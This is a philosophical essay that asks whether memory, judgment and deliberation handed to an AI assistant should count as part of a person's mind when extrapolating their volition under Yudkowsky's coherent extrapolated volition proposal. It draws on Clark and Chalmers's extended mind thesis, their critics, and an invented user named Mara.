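# The extended mind and AI assistants: whether thinking handed to an AI is part of a person's own volition

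## What it means to extrapolate a person's volition, and why assistants complicate it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, and should act on the wishes they would then share. He argued against having programmers write their own moral rules into it or having it do whatever people ask.

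To extrapolate people's volition, the AI has to start from people as they are now. In 2004 this seemed to mean reading brains well enough. Since then, many people have started using AI assistants to remember things, weigh options and talk through decisions. These assistants are usually built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent text of their own. Some philosophers defend the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind when they play the right role. If those philosophers are right about assistants, an AI that read only brains would miss part of the people it was trying to serve. If they are wrong, an AI that also read the assistants would be taking some of its evidence about human wishes from other machines.

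### Volition and decision

Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but it is in box B. Fred chose box A, but in the sense Yudkowsky calls volition, he wanted box B all along. A person's volition is what they want underneath a particular decision, and extrapolating it means working out what they would want without mistakes of fact or reasoning.

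Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him much, and Yudkowsky offers four reasons why. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently, which he would not do with box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong. And he would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four reasons favor box B, so it hardly matters which one a helper goes by. They can conflict in other cases, because people get used to things, and someone may look back contentedly on a choice they would have refused if they had known everything beforehand.

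A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to act on it. The helper could tell him to ask for box B, open both boxes in front of him, secretly move the diamond, or let him learn to choose more carefully.

People extrapolate one another's volition like this all the time without noticing. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory wiki Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. Most people would bring the lemonade.

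The step gets longer as the question gets harder. Yudkowsky turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he had a view, and he might come out of those years with any of several views. Yudkowsky has three measures for this sort of trouble, which he calls ad hoc:

- *Spread* is the extent to which an extrapolation fails to settle on one answer. If there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can compute which way it will go, his volition about the banana has spread.
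- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, and would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as they are today. Box B lies at a short distance, because Fred would agree at once. A want that he would accept only after long education and argument lies at a medium distance, and one that he would find blankly incomprehensible at a long distance.

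Yudkowsky uses these measures to limit when an AI acts. Where spread and muddle are high, he wants a young AI to leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut down, and never guess. In the first version of his rules, distant wants also count more as reasons against acting than as reasons to act. If an unimaginably wiser future self would be horrified by a plan, that is a good reason to hold off, but if that self would adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. He sets a much tighter limit between human beings, where a friend should extrapolate no further than the point where the other person would readily agree.

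### The formula, clause by clause

Yudkowsky states the proposal in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it clause by clause. The sentence describes what we would wish for if we were different in certain ways.

*Knew more* covers the diamond case, where the question is what Fred would ask for if he knew the fact he is missing. *Thought faster* covers better thinking as well as quicker thinking. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week on the problem, find and prefer a simpler way using three ropes and a teddy bear.

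Yudkowsky illustrates *were more the people we wished we were* with Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. So Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition at a medium distance. The example shows that the procedure can depart far from what a person sincerely says they want, and that it needs some way to tell which of Fred's conflicting attitudes should correct the others. Arbital acknowledges that this part of the extrapolation raises further questions about which parts of a self get to control which.

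Yudkowsky's phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the AI should extrapolate how people would change one another, not who each would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. So under CEV, the fact that an assistant influenced what a person wants cannot by itself be a reason to exclude that want. Otherwise, wants shaped by parents, friends and books would be excluded too.

Two clauses deal with combining many people's volitions. Under the first, the AI acts *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges*, and leaves options open where humanity's future choices are too hard to predict. Under the second, it acts *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one in 60%, so this differs from counting votes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong,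 includes a clarification from Yudkowsky that extrapolated people may well disagree, and that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere. Arbital gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but they need not agree about pizza toppings.

The remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that a person's volition includes only the desires the person would want counted. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* means that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky thought of CEV as a starting procedure, whose first serious task would be to find out whether people wanted something other than CEV.

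When asked how anyone "extrapolates" what a person would think, he described an idealised experiment in which you put new knowledge into someone's mind, have them think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would only approximate the result, in as much detail as it could predict.

Nobody has built a system that carries out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that his essay described what he wanted and left out how to do it. Arbital's article on CEV treats it as far too hard for a first advanced AI, because the mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and even interpreting a phrase like "know more" requires a good understanding of human values. The article recommends first building a more limited machine for particular tasks, with CEV as a goal people might agree on for a second. In a note added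 to the same page in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for unenhanced humans to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate. The ideal is still useful here because any program that tries to serve what its user really wants has to take something as the user, and CEV requires a precise account of what that is, which a more modest system can leave vague.

### Where the extrapolation starts

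The extrapolation base is the set of minds, and the parts of them, from which the extrapolation starts. The usual proposal is to start from the minds of all living humans. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote of "humanity's billions as they exist today", and Arbital keeps the same group, including small children and uncontacted tribes who know nothing of AI. Its main argument is that "everyone now alive" is simple to define and fair, since it covers everybody who could feel cheated if the builders left them out. Leaving out animals and the dead matters less than it seems to, because the living, once extrapolated, can decide to count them. Including animals from the start would lock in a choice that people might later recognise as a mistake.

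A commenter on the Arbital article finds the line less natural. The commenter lists alternatives, such as giving equal weight to everyone who ever lived or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them stands out enough to settle the argument.

That dispute, over whom to include, gets far more attention than the question of how much of each person to include. Yudkowsky answers the second question almost in passing, when he describes what the AI would work from. It would combine a complete readout of Fred's brain-state, or an approximate model of his mind-state, with other things it knows, such as which box holds the diamond. For someone who does all their thinking in their head, a brain-state and a mind-state are much the same. But if part of Fred's mind were outside his brain, even a perfect brain scan would be an incomplete record of him.

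Every later step of an extrapolation builds on its starting point. Yudkowsky pictures a person's volition as a mountain that the AI must climb from the foothills, which are the person as they are now. An AI needs some version of Fred to start from before it can ask what a wiser Fred would count as wise. Yudkowsky also saw that extrapolating from the present mind alone could go wrong. The extrapolated volition of an infant, or of a person with Alzheimer's disease, might lack the moral and social complexity needed even to want rescuing. That was one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity collectively, and it leaves open how to treat a competent adult who has moved some of her thinking into a machine.

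### What people hand over to assistants

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Offloading to AI assistants comes in three kinds, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

The most familiar kind is *memory*, in which the assistant stores what a person would otherwise have to remember. A paper notebook does this too, but its owner writes it. OpenAI describes a background process called dreaming that builds ChatGPT's memory from a user's past conversations. The Decoder reported that users can open a summary page and correct what they find there. Users who never open that page have a record about themselves that they neither wrote nor checked.

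A person offloads *judgment* when they let the assistant assess or rank things, such as which candidate is stronger or which contract is safer. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers a way to study usage data from its assistant, Claude. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it examined. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted the output before using it, but they varied in how much of it they understood. So the typical user in this data hands over parts of a judgment while still directing the work, which makes it hard to say afterwards whose judgment it was.

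*Deliberation* is the back-and-forth of making up one's mind. The assistant supplies considerations, objections and ways of framing the choice, and the person's view forms during the exchange. The result is a change in the person, whereas memory and judgment produce a stored note or a ranked list that someone could in principle inspect.

Very many people could do these things, since ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), published after an OpenAI press briefing on 2 December. The article also describes the company's "dots", always-on agents that watch a user's email and calendar and flag things unprompted, so an assistant may now raise a matter before its user thinks to ask.

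How often people bring decisions to assistants depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier found that people asked what they themselves should do in about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%. Three-quarters of those conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money. Claude's users are not a representative sample, and transcripts cannot show whether an answer changed someone's mind. United Nations University, summarising an analysis of ChatGPT messages, gives a share of around 29% for "practical guidance", but that broader category includes workout plans and ideas for hobbies. The 6% figure is more relevant to volition, and some of the conversations it covers concern the largest choices people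 make.

### Mara

Mara is an invented person who offloads all three. She is fifty-three, teaches chemistry, and has used the same assistant for four years.

Mara's assistant keeps her notes. She dictated some of them, and the assistant wrote the rest from its conversations with her. One note records something her father said on a walk two winters ago, that he would rather go into a home than see her give up her job. Mara has forgotten this, but if she asked the assistant what her father had said on the subject, she would have it in seconds.

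Every December, a woman's AI assistant ranks a dozen charities, and she gives to the top four. She once told it that she cared about children's health and about her own town. She could not explain why the malaria charity ranks above the local hospice, and she has never changed the order.

For six weeks she has also spent most evenings discussing with the assistant whether to move her father into care. He is eighty-four and has fallen twice. She was firmly against the move at first but now leans towards it, for reasons she finds convincing. Several of those reasons first appeared in the assistant's replies.

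Now suppose that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined, separate from her assistant, sets out to extrapolate Mara's volition. It must decide whether to treat the assistant's contribution as part of Mara or as part of the world around her. If the charity ranking is part of Mara, the AI starts from a woman with fairly definite priorities and improves on them. If the ranking is a fact about the world, like the position of the diamond, the AI starts from a woman who cares about children and her town, and works out the order afresh. The choice may matter less for her father's remark, because an AI that imagines Mara knowing more would include what he said anyway. The six weeks of conversation are harder to classify. They could be thinking that Mara has already done, which the extrapolation should continue, or an outside influence that reached her before the extrapolation began.

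## The view that the assistant is part of the person's mind

An AI extrapolating Mara's volition would have good reason to count her assistant as part of her if the extended mind thesis is true of assistants. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the standard argument for the thesis in *The extended mind* (1998). They discuss thinking first, then belief, and reach desire and the self only on the last two pages.

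### From a Tetris button to Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which a 90-degree turn took about 1,000 milliseconds in the head, but about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it is one way they work out where the shape should go.

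Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the one obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. That difference can't settle the matter, because the question is whether thinking stops at the skull. Their general rule, which later writers call the parity principle, is that if a part of the world does a job people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

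Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, like thinking, aren't always confined to the brain. They compare two people going to a museum. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was there before she recalled the address, just as people believe thousands of things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

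Clark and Chalmers think it adds an unnecessary step to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory, and Otto relies on his notebook as constantly as she relies on her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. The simplest explanation is that the two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, even though nothing in their heads differs.

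Clark and Chalmers consider several possible differences between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory, and respond to each. Otto could lose the notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and she forgets things when she drinks. Otto's access to his information is slower, but a woman with a poor connection to her own memory would still have beliefs. Otto has to read his information, but the Terminator in the film also sees what he recalls displayed in front of him, and this still counts as memory.

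Clark and Chalmers allow that people may not ordinarily use the word "belief" in a way that covers Otto, but they say people ought to, because the wider notion explains more. Their argument is therefore partly a recommendation about how best to explain what people do. An AI trying to predict where Otto will walk should accept that recommendation, but one trying to learn what Otto himself wishes would need some further reason to draw the boundary of his mind in the same place.

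### The conditions

Plenty of information lies within a person's reach without being something they believe. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

- *Availability.* Otto always has the notebook, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it.
- *Easy access.* He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
- *Automatic trust.* When he looks something up, he accepts it without further thought.
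- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are confident that availability, easy access and automatic trust matter to whether information in a notebook counts as a person's belief. They are unsure whether the person must also have endorsed the information in the past, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They give no general answer to whether Otto would believe something that another person had written in his notebook.

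The conditions can be met to different degrees. If the owner of a personal organiser sometimes says "I don't know" when the answer is in the organiser, its contents count less clearly as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers expect the Internet to fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. They think certain files on a person's own computer may meet the conditions.

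### From believing to wanting

In the museum example, Otto's desire to see the exhibition is in his head, and the notebook supplies only an address. Extrapolation starts from what people want as well as what they believe, so the argument needs more than this example.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to wanting when they discuss whether one person's mind could partly consist of another's, and they see no reason why not. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might hold beliefs for the other as the notebook does for Otto, provided there is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. An earlier draft, also titled *The Extended Mind*, gives the real example of the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and recognised people for him. The published paper adds that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant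 might store that person's beliefs about their favourite meals, and says in brackets that this might even be a case of "extended desire".

That bracket is all they say about it, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. If beliefs and desires are both defined by the roles they play in guiding action, then location should matter no more for desires than for beliefs. The best example might be a will. Otto thinks hard about his, decides to leave his house to his niece, and writes the decision down. A year later he has forgotten it, but when a lawyer asks what he wants, he reads the entry and signs. It seems fair to say that all year he wanted his niece to have the house.

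The waiter is a less clear case. He knows what a diner likes from watching the diner choose, and if the diner's tastes change, his information is out of date. A different waiter might pick a new dish every week for a customer who eats whatever comes. The customer may be happy with these picks, but they aren't a record of anything the customer wanted beforehand. An AI assistant can act like either waiter, often in the same conversation.

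Clark and Chalmers then argue that an extended mind means an extended self. Most people accept that beliefs they aren't currently thinking about are part of who they are. If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, then part of Otto is too. Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. An AI that accepted this view would have to treat Mara's notes as more than evidence about her.

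### What philosophers have said about language models

Clark still holds the view. In the abstract of *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes him as saying that the brain "is unconcerned about where and how things get done". If he's right, people who use an assistant are drawing on outside resources to think, as people always have. That doesn't show that the assistant is part of the person's mind, since people also draw on encyclopedias and other people's advice.

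In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested the thesis on Digital Andy, a system they built. They cut 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into passages. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model with an instruction to answer as Clark. The store of passages corresponds to Otto's notebook, and the language model corresponds to Otto. So they were asking whether the store extends the model, rather than whether the model extends its user.

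One difficulty, which also arises for users, was that the model already had a fair amount of information about Clark's work. When the researchers switched off the lookup and simply told the model to impersonate him, some of its answers were nearly as good. They call this the redundancy problem, and think it does little harm as long as the model actually uses what it looks up. Similarly, if Inga kept a notebook and acted on its entries, it wouldn't matter that she also had a good memory. If she read an entry and then ignored it, the notebook would no longer be functioning as memory.

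The agency problem is harder. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the application does all of Digital Andy's looking up and the model receives the result. The process starts and ends with the application, so one could as easily say that the model extends the application. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, although they add in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that not all three agree on how much the problem matters. They think newer models that decide for themselves when to look something up may avoid the problem.

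Otto might also have a helper, George, who looks things up for him. Smart and colleagues suggest that the notebook could still count as Otto's memory if George acts at Otto's request, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs. The always-on agents described earlier do roughly the latter when they read a user's email and raise things unprompted. So acting unprompted doesn't automatically rule out an assistant as part of the user's mind, but the assistant would have to serve needs the user already has.

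In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) considered the question from the user's side, before today's assistants existed. They define a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside the person, coupled to them in a way that enables or improves their thinking, whose benefit is lost when it is removed. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, which together form a single thinker, and A + E for a person and a system that work side by side without forming one.

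Hernández-Orallo and Vold place extenders on a continuum from work that a person hands over completely to skills that a person has absorbed and can use unaided. For example, someone who feeds a novel into a translation program and uses the output unchanged has outsourced the job, while someone who studies the output and learns to translate that way has internalised the skill. Only the translator in between counts as extended, leaving the easy sentences to the program, translating the hard ones, and correcting the program where it tends to go wrong. They also call the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial", because a tool that pursues the task on its own is a collaborator.

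In an interview transcribed on organism.earth as *What is Extended Mind?*, Chalmers says that a phone, Google or the Internet can in principle do the job of biological memory. Language models may be harder to treat as tools. In the lecture abstract *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) holds that they are at least "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If so, counting Mara's assistant as part of Mara could bring something like another agent's desires into her volition.

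Noller (2025), by contrast, argues that language models should be governed as parts of extended human agency, not as moral subjects in their own right. Writers may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A program that finishes sentences is much more like a notebook than an agent that manages a calendar is.

### The conditions and an assistant with lasting memory

To meet Clark and Chalmers's *availability* condition, a person must rarely act on a matter without consulting the assistant. It isn't enough that an assistant of late 2026 is on the user's phone all day and keeps what it has learned from one conversation to the next. Mara probably meets the condition for appointments and for her father's medical history, but not for most of what she does at school. An occasional outage doesn't matter much, since Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. Replacing the assistant's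 underlying language model is a bigger change, and nothing quite like it happens to a notebook.

*Easy access* depends on how the system searches. One of Clark's books mentions his cat, Lolo. Digital Andy could answer a question about the cat when Smart and colleagues stored Clark's works paragraph by paragraph, but it failed to recognise that he had a cat when they stored the same works in longer sections, even though the passage was included both times. Retrieval has improved since those tests in December 2023, but an assistant's user still can't leaf through everything as Otto can. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to credit someone with a belief if retrieving it was a struggle and didn't always work.

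Assistants differ most from notebooks on *past endorsement*. Feng and Liu, in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, point out that external memory traditionally required someone to record things on purpose, and that personalised AI tools change this. ChatGPT's background process, for example, writes its own record from a user's conversations. Many of the entries restate things the user said and meant, so the user did endorse them, but earlier and in other words. Others are inferences the user has never seen.

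Suppose Mara's father says he would rather go into a home than see her give up her job, and her assistant condenses this into "father prefers a care home". If belief requires past endorsement, Mara doesn't believe the summary, because she never accepted it. If it doesn't, she may already believe it, as Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street, although Twin Otto at least made the mistake himself. This seems to me a strong reason to keep the past endorsement condition for the purpose of extrapolation, even though it is the one Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, because without it a summarising error becomes one of Mara's beliefs as soon as she would be ready to trust it.

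### The trouble with trust

*Automatic trust* creates a dilemma. If Mara checks what her assistant tells her, by asking where a claim came from or comparing it with what she remembers, she is treating it like a colleague whose word she weighs before accepting it, and she fails the condition. If she never checks, she meets the condition, but only by being careless with a system whose mistakes are as fluent as everything else it writes. The people whose minds extend furthest into their assistants would then be the least attentive. Otto hardly faces this problem, because he wrote everything in his notebook himself.

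One reply is that a person can trust something by default and still check it now and then. Inga doesn't verify her memories, but if she arrived at 53rd Street and found a car park, she would start to doubt her memory of where the museum is. Mara could likewise accept what her assistant tells her until something looks wrong. This works only to the extent that mistakes look wrong, and a language model's mistakes often look plausible.

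A better reply is that Mara's past checking may justify her trust. Perhaps she checked everything for the first year, found the assistant reliable about names and dates, and then stopped. Her trust would now be automatic without being careless. Clark and Chalmers already allow that trust, reliance and accessibility may hold only in particular domains, so she could trust the assistant about dates and go on checking what it says about medicines. This reply has two limits. A new model may not be as reliable as the one she checked. And she can only establish that the assistant is reliable where she has something to check its answers against, which she has for the date of a hospital appointment but not for whether malaria should come before the hospice.

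Or a defender can accept that some users are careless but deny that this matters. Clark and Chalmers were asking what makes something a belief, and someone who believes every rumour still has beliefs, just badly supported ones. I think this succeeds as a defence of the thesis. It also creates little difficulty for an extrapolating AI on matters of fact, because extrapolation starts by correcting mistaken beliefs.

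Mistaken wants are harder to correct than mistaken beliefs. Twin Otto's notebook entry is wrong because the museum is somewhere else. But if Mara carelessly picks up a priority from her assistant, there may be no fact that shows it to be a mistake. The AI would have to correct it by appealing to something else Mara cares about, and if the assistant is part of her mind, that might have come from the assistant too.

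### Starting from person and assistant together

On this view, the extrapolation base for Mara is Mara and her assistant as one system, so the AI doing the extrapolation would have to read her notes as well as her brain. It couldn't start by imagining her without the assistant, just as it couldn't start by imagining Inga without her long-term memory. Hernández-Orallo and Vold similarly conclude that, in present-day policy, nobody should interfere with a person's extended mind without permission, or take it away because the person can no longer pay for it.

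Yudkowsky's idealised experiment extrapolates a person's volition by having her think for a year and then grow up for another fifty. If the assistant is part of the person, it presumably thinks and grows up with her, and keeps suggesting considerations throughout. The habits of suggestion it got from a company's training would then help shape the answer at every step. Otto's notebook doesn't raise this worry, because after fifty years it would hold whatever Otto had written in it.

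A defender could avoid much of this by counting Mara's notes as part of her mind, but not the language model that reads them. The notes are about her and exist for her, while the model serves millions of other people. Clark and Chalmers draw a similar line between the files on someone's own computer, which may count as part of their mind, and the Internet, which probably doesn't. The AI would then start from Mara and her notes, and treat the model as part of the world. This seems the most defensible version of the view, but it covers only the offloading of memory. When the assistant ranks charities or argues about care homes, the model does the reasoning.

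### Mara's notes, her charities and her father

*Her notes* come closest to Otto's notebook. Mara can retrieve her father's remark in seconds, she would accept it, and it's there because she once told the assistant about it. The main weakness of the comparison is that Otto habitually looks things up, whereas Mara has forgotten the remark and might never think to ask. An assistant that brought it up during one of their evening conversations would be playing George's role, and she certainly needs the information.

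Extrapolation would supply a fact like this anyway, so whether the notes are part of her mind matters more when they record something she wanted. Suppose that three years ago she dictated a resolution never to decide anything about her father while exhausted, and has since forgotten it. An AI that read only her brain could tell the extrapolated Mara, as a piece of information, that she once made this resolution. An AI that accepted the thesis would treat the resolution as one she still holds, just as Otto still wanted his niece to have the house.

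*Her charities* are a harder case. The parity principle gives some support for counting the ranking as hers. If a process in Mara's head put malaria above the hospice and she couldn't say why, people would call it a gut feeling and would not doubt that it was hers. It also doesn't matter that the assistant compares charities in a way no brain would. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on extended systems whose inner and outer parts are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated".

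The ranking isn't integrated with the rest of her thinking. A gut feeling would also affect which appeal letters she opened or how she felt when the hospice closed a ward, but the ranking comes up only once a year. If a friend asked her in June whether malaria matters more to her than the hospice, she would have to say she didn't know, which Clark and Chalmers treat as a sign that something isn't quite a belief. By Hernández-Orallo and Vold's standard, she has outsourced the job, like the person with the novel. She would be closer to the working translator if she moved charities up and down the list and knew what the assistant tended to overlook. The two concerns she gave it, children's health and her own town, do belong to her.

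The view is weakest for Mara's conversations about her father, although the 1998 paper gives it some support. Clark and Chalmers mention people brainstorming around a table, and a philosopher who thinks best by writing, as examples of thinking that extends into the world. They even suggest that some social activity might be less like communication and more like thought, and Mara's evening conversations could be described the same way.

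But a brainstorming group has several thinkers, and it isn't obvious whose thinking the result is. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, the evenings look like A + E, because the assistant introduces reasons that Mara hadn't considered and answers her objections, which is more autonomy than they allow an extender. In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark writes that thinking can extend beyond the organism, but that the organism remains its core and "currently the most active element". By that test, Mara may no longer have been the most active element on some of those evenings. The question that Smart and colleagues raised about Digital Andy also applies here. If Mara and the assistant shape each other's contributions equally, there is no more reason to call the assistant part of Mara's thinking than to call Mara part of the assistant's.

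The transcripts might help settle how active she was, since they would show who raised each consideration, which of the assistant's points she rejected, and whether she ever changed the subject. The more she steered the conversations, the more they look like a philosopher working out a view in writing, rather than someone accepting whatever she is told. Either way, her new leaning is now in her own head, so an AI that scanned only her brain would find it, along with the reasons she gives for it. But the scan couldn't settle whether she reached it by thinking or by taking advice.

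## The view that the assistant is something the person uses or consults

Critics of the extended mind thesis can agree that Otto depends on his notebook and that Mara often thinks better with her assistant than without it. They deny that depending on something makes it part of one's mind. If they are right, an AI extrapolating Mara's volition should start from Mara alone. Her assistant would be part of the world outside her, something she uses and sometimes asks for advice.

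### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have argued since 2001 that the extended mind thesis confuses coupling, in which two things affect each other closely and reliably, with constitution, in which one thing is part of another. In their example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and turns on the air conditioning, which cools the room and straightens the strip. The strip and the room are tightly coupled, but only the strip bends. In the same way, Otto's notebook could guide everything he does while the remembering happens only in Otto.

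Adams and Aizawa mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that two plus two makes four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies by asking why a neuron in a monkey's brain thought there was a spiral in front of it. The neuron doesn't think, but it is part of a monkey that sees. Likewise, Clark claims that Otto and his notebook together form a system that remembers, not that the notebook itself thinks. He treats their close coupling as the reason to call them one system.

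Adams and Aizawa can still ask why close coupling should make two things that work well together into one system. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short research proposal, offers a test. A component belongs to a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and vice versa. Researchers would alter a model's memory or training and see whether its user reasons differently, then alter the user's goals and see whether the model's outputs change.

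Mara and her assistant would surely pass the test of mutual influence. But so would Mara and a sister she talks to every day, and few people would call the sister part of Mara's mind. The proposal therefore also measures how integrated the person and the system are, along eight dimensions from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. Whether the assistant counts as part of Mara's mind has to depend mostly on this measure.

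### A mark of the mental

Adams and Aizawa also think that nobody can say whether thinking spreads beyond the skull without first saying what makes a process thinking. Their answer is that only *non-derived content* is a mark of thinking. Such content doesn't depend on people agreeing what something stands for. Inga's memory of 53rd Street has it, whereas ink on a page refers to the street only because people have agreed to use letters and numerals that way.

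Clark points out that people also use conventional symbols in their heads. Someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is certainly thinking, even though the circles have their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa don't insist that every part of a thought process have non-derived content, so Otto and his notebook might together count as a thought process because of what Otto's brain contributes. *Extended mathematical cognition* answers the objection by arguing instead that some mathematical representations outside the head have non-derived content of their own.

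Other writers have proposed immediacy as the mark of the mental. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes their argument that the content of a mental act is present to a person with nothing in between, whereas Otto has to look his up in a notebook. The essay objects that this applies only to conscious thought. Clark and Chalmers were discussing beliefs that people aren't currently thinking about, and the museum's address isn't present to Inga either until she recalls it.

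Some defenders of extension have accepted the demand for a mark of the cognitive and tried to meet it. In *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, Rowlands (2009) proposed conditions under which processes outside the body can count as cognitive. One is that the process must belong to the person who ends up with its result. Few people would doubt that Otto's use of his notebook belongs to him, but the dispute about Mara's assistant is over whether the reasoning belongs to her.

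A language model also poses a problem for defenders who try to meet the demand for non-derived content. If its words mean something only because people can read them, their content is derived, like that of the ink in Otto's notebook. If the model has something like beliefs of its own, as Chalmers suspects, its words might have content that doesn't come from readers. But that content would belong to the model, which is no reason to count it as Mara's.

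### Minds that lean on tools

The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts most of the facts that Clark relies on. On his *embedded* view, human thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings, but these are not part of that thinking. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, embedded and extended theorists differ over whether some parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. Theorists of both kinds would predict that Otto gets lost without his notebook.

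Rupert prefers the embedded view because psychology already has a definite subject, the abilities that a person carries from situation to situation. Those abilities have peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, people who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the first word, because the old pair interferes. Otto can cross out one entry in his notebook and write another with no such difficulty. Rupert concludes that the notebook and human memory are different kinds of thing, and that a science of memory gains nothing by grouping them together.

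Clark thinks this ties the standard too closely to the details of human brains. A Martian whose memories never interfered with one another would still remember where the museum was. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, similarly suggest that if Otto's notebook helps us explain his behaviour in everyday terms as well as a biological memory would, the two may deserve equal standing.

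That is a good reply for explaining why Otto walked to 53rd Street. The differences Rupert points to matter more for extrapolation, because the AI has to work out how a person would change over many years. A wish in someone's memory fades, merges with other wishes and looks different after a bereavement or a new friendship, while a written wish stays the same until somebody edits it. An AI would therefore get one of them wrong if it extrapolated both in the same way.

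Critics also worry about *cognitive bloat*. If reliable use were enough to make something part of a mind, minds would include phones, street signs and helpful colleagues. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are supposed to prevent this. *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* argues that defenders need to find separate conditions for extension into the body, physical surroundings, stores of information and other people. If so, the conditions for other people may be the relevant ones for an assistant, since it responds to the person as well as storing information. Meeting every condition designed for a notebook would then not settle whether the assistant is part of the person's mind.

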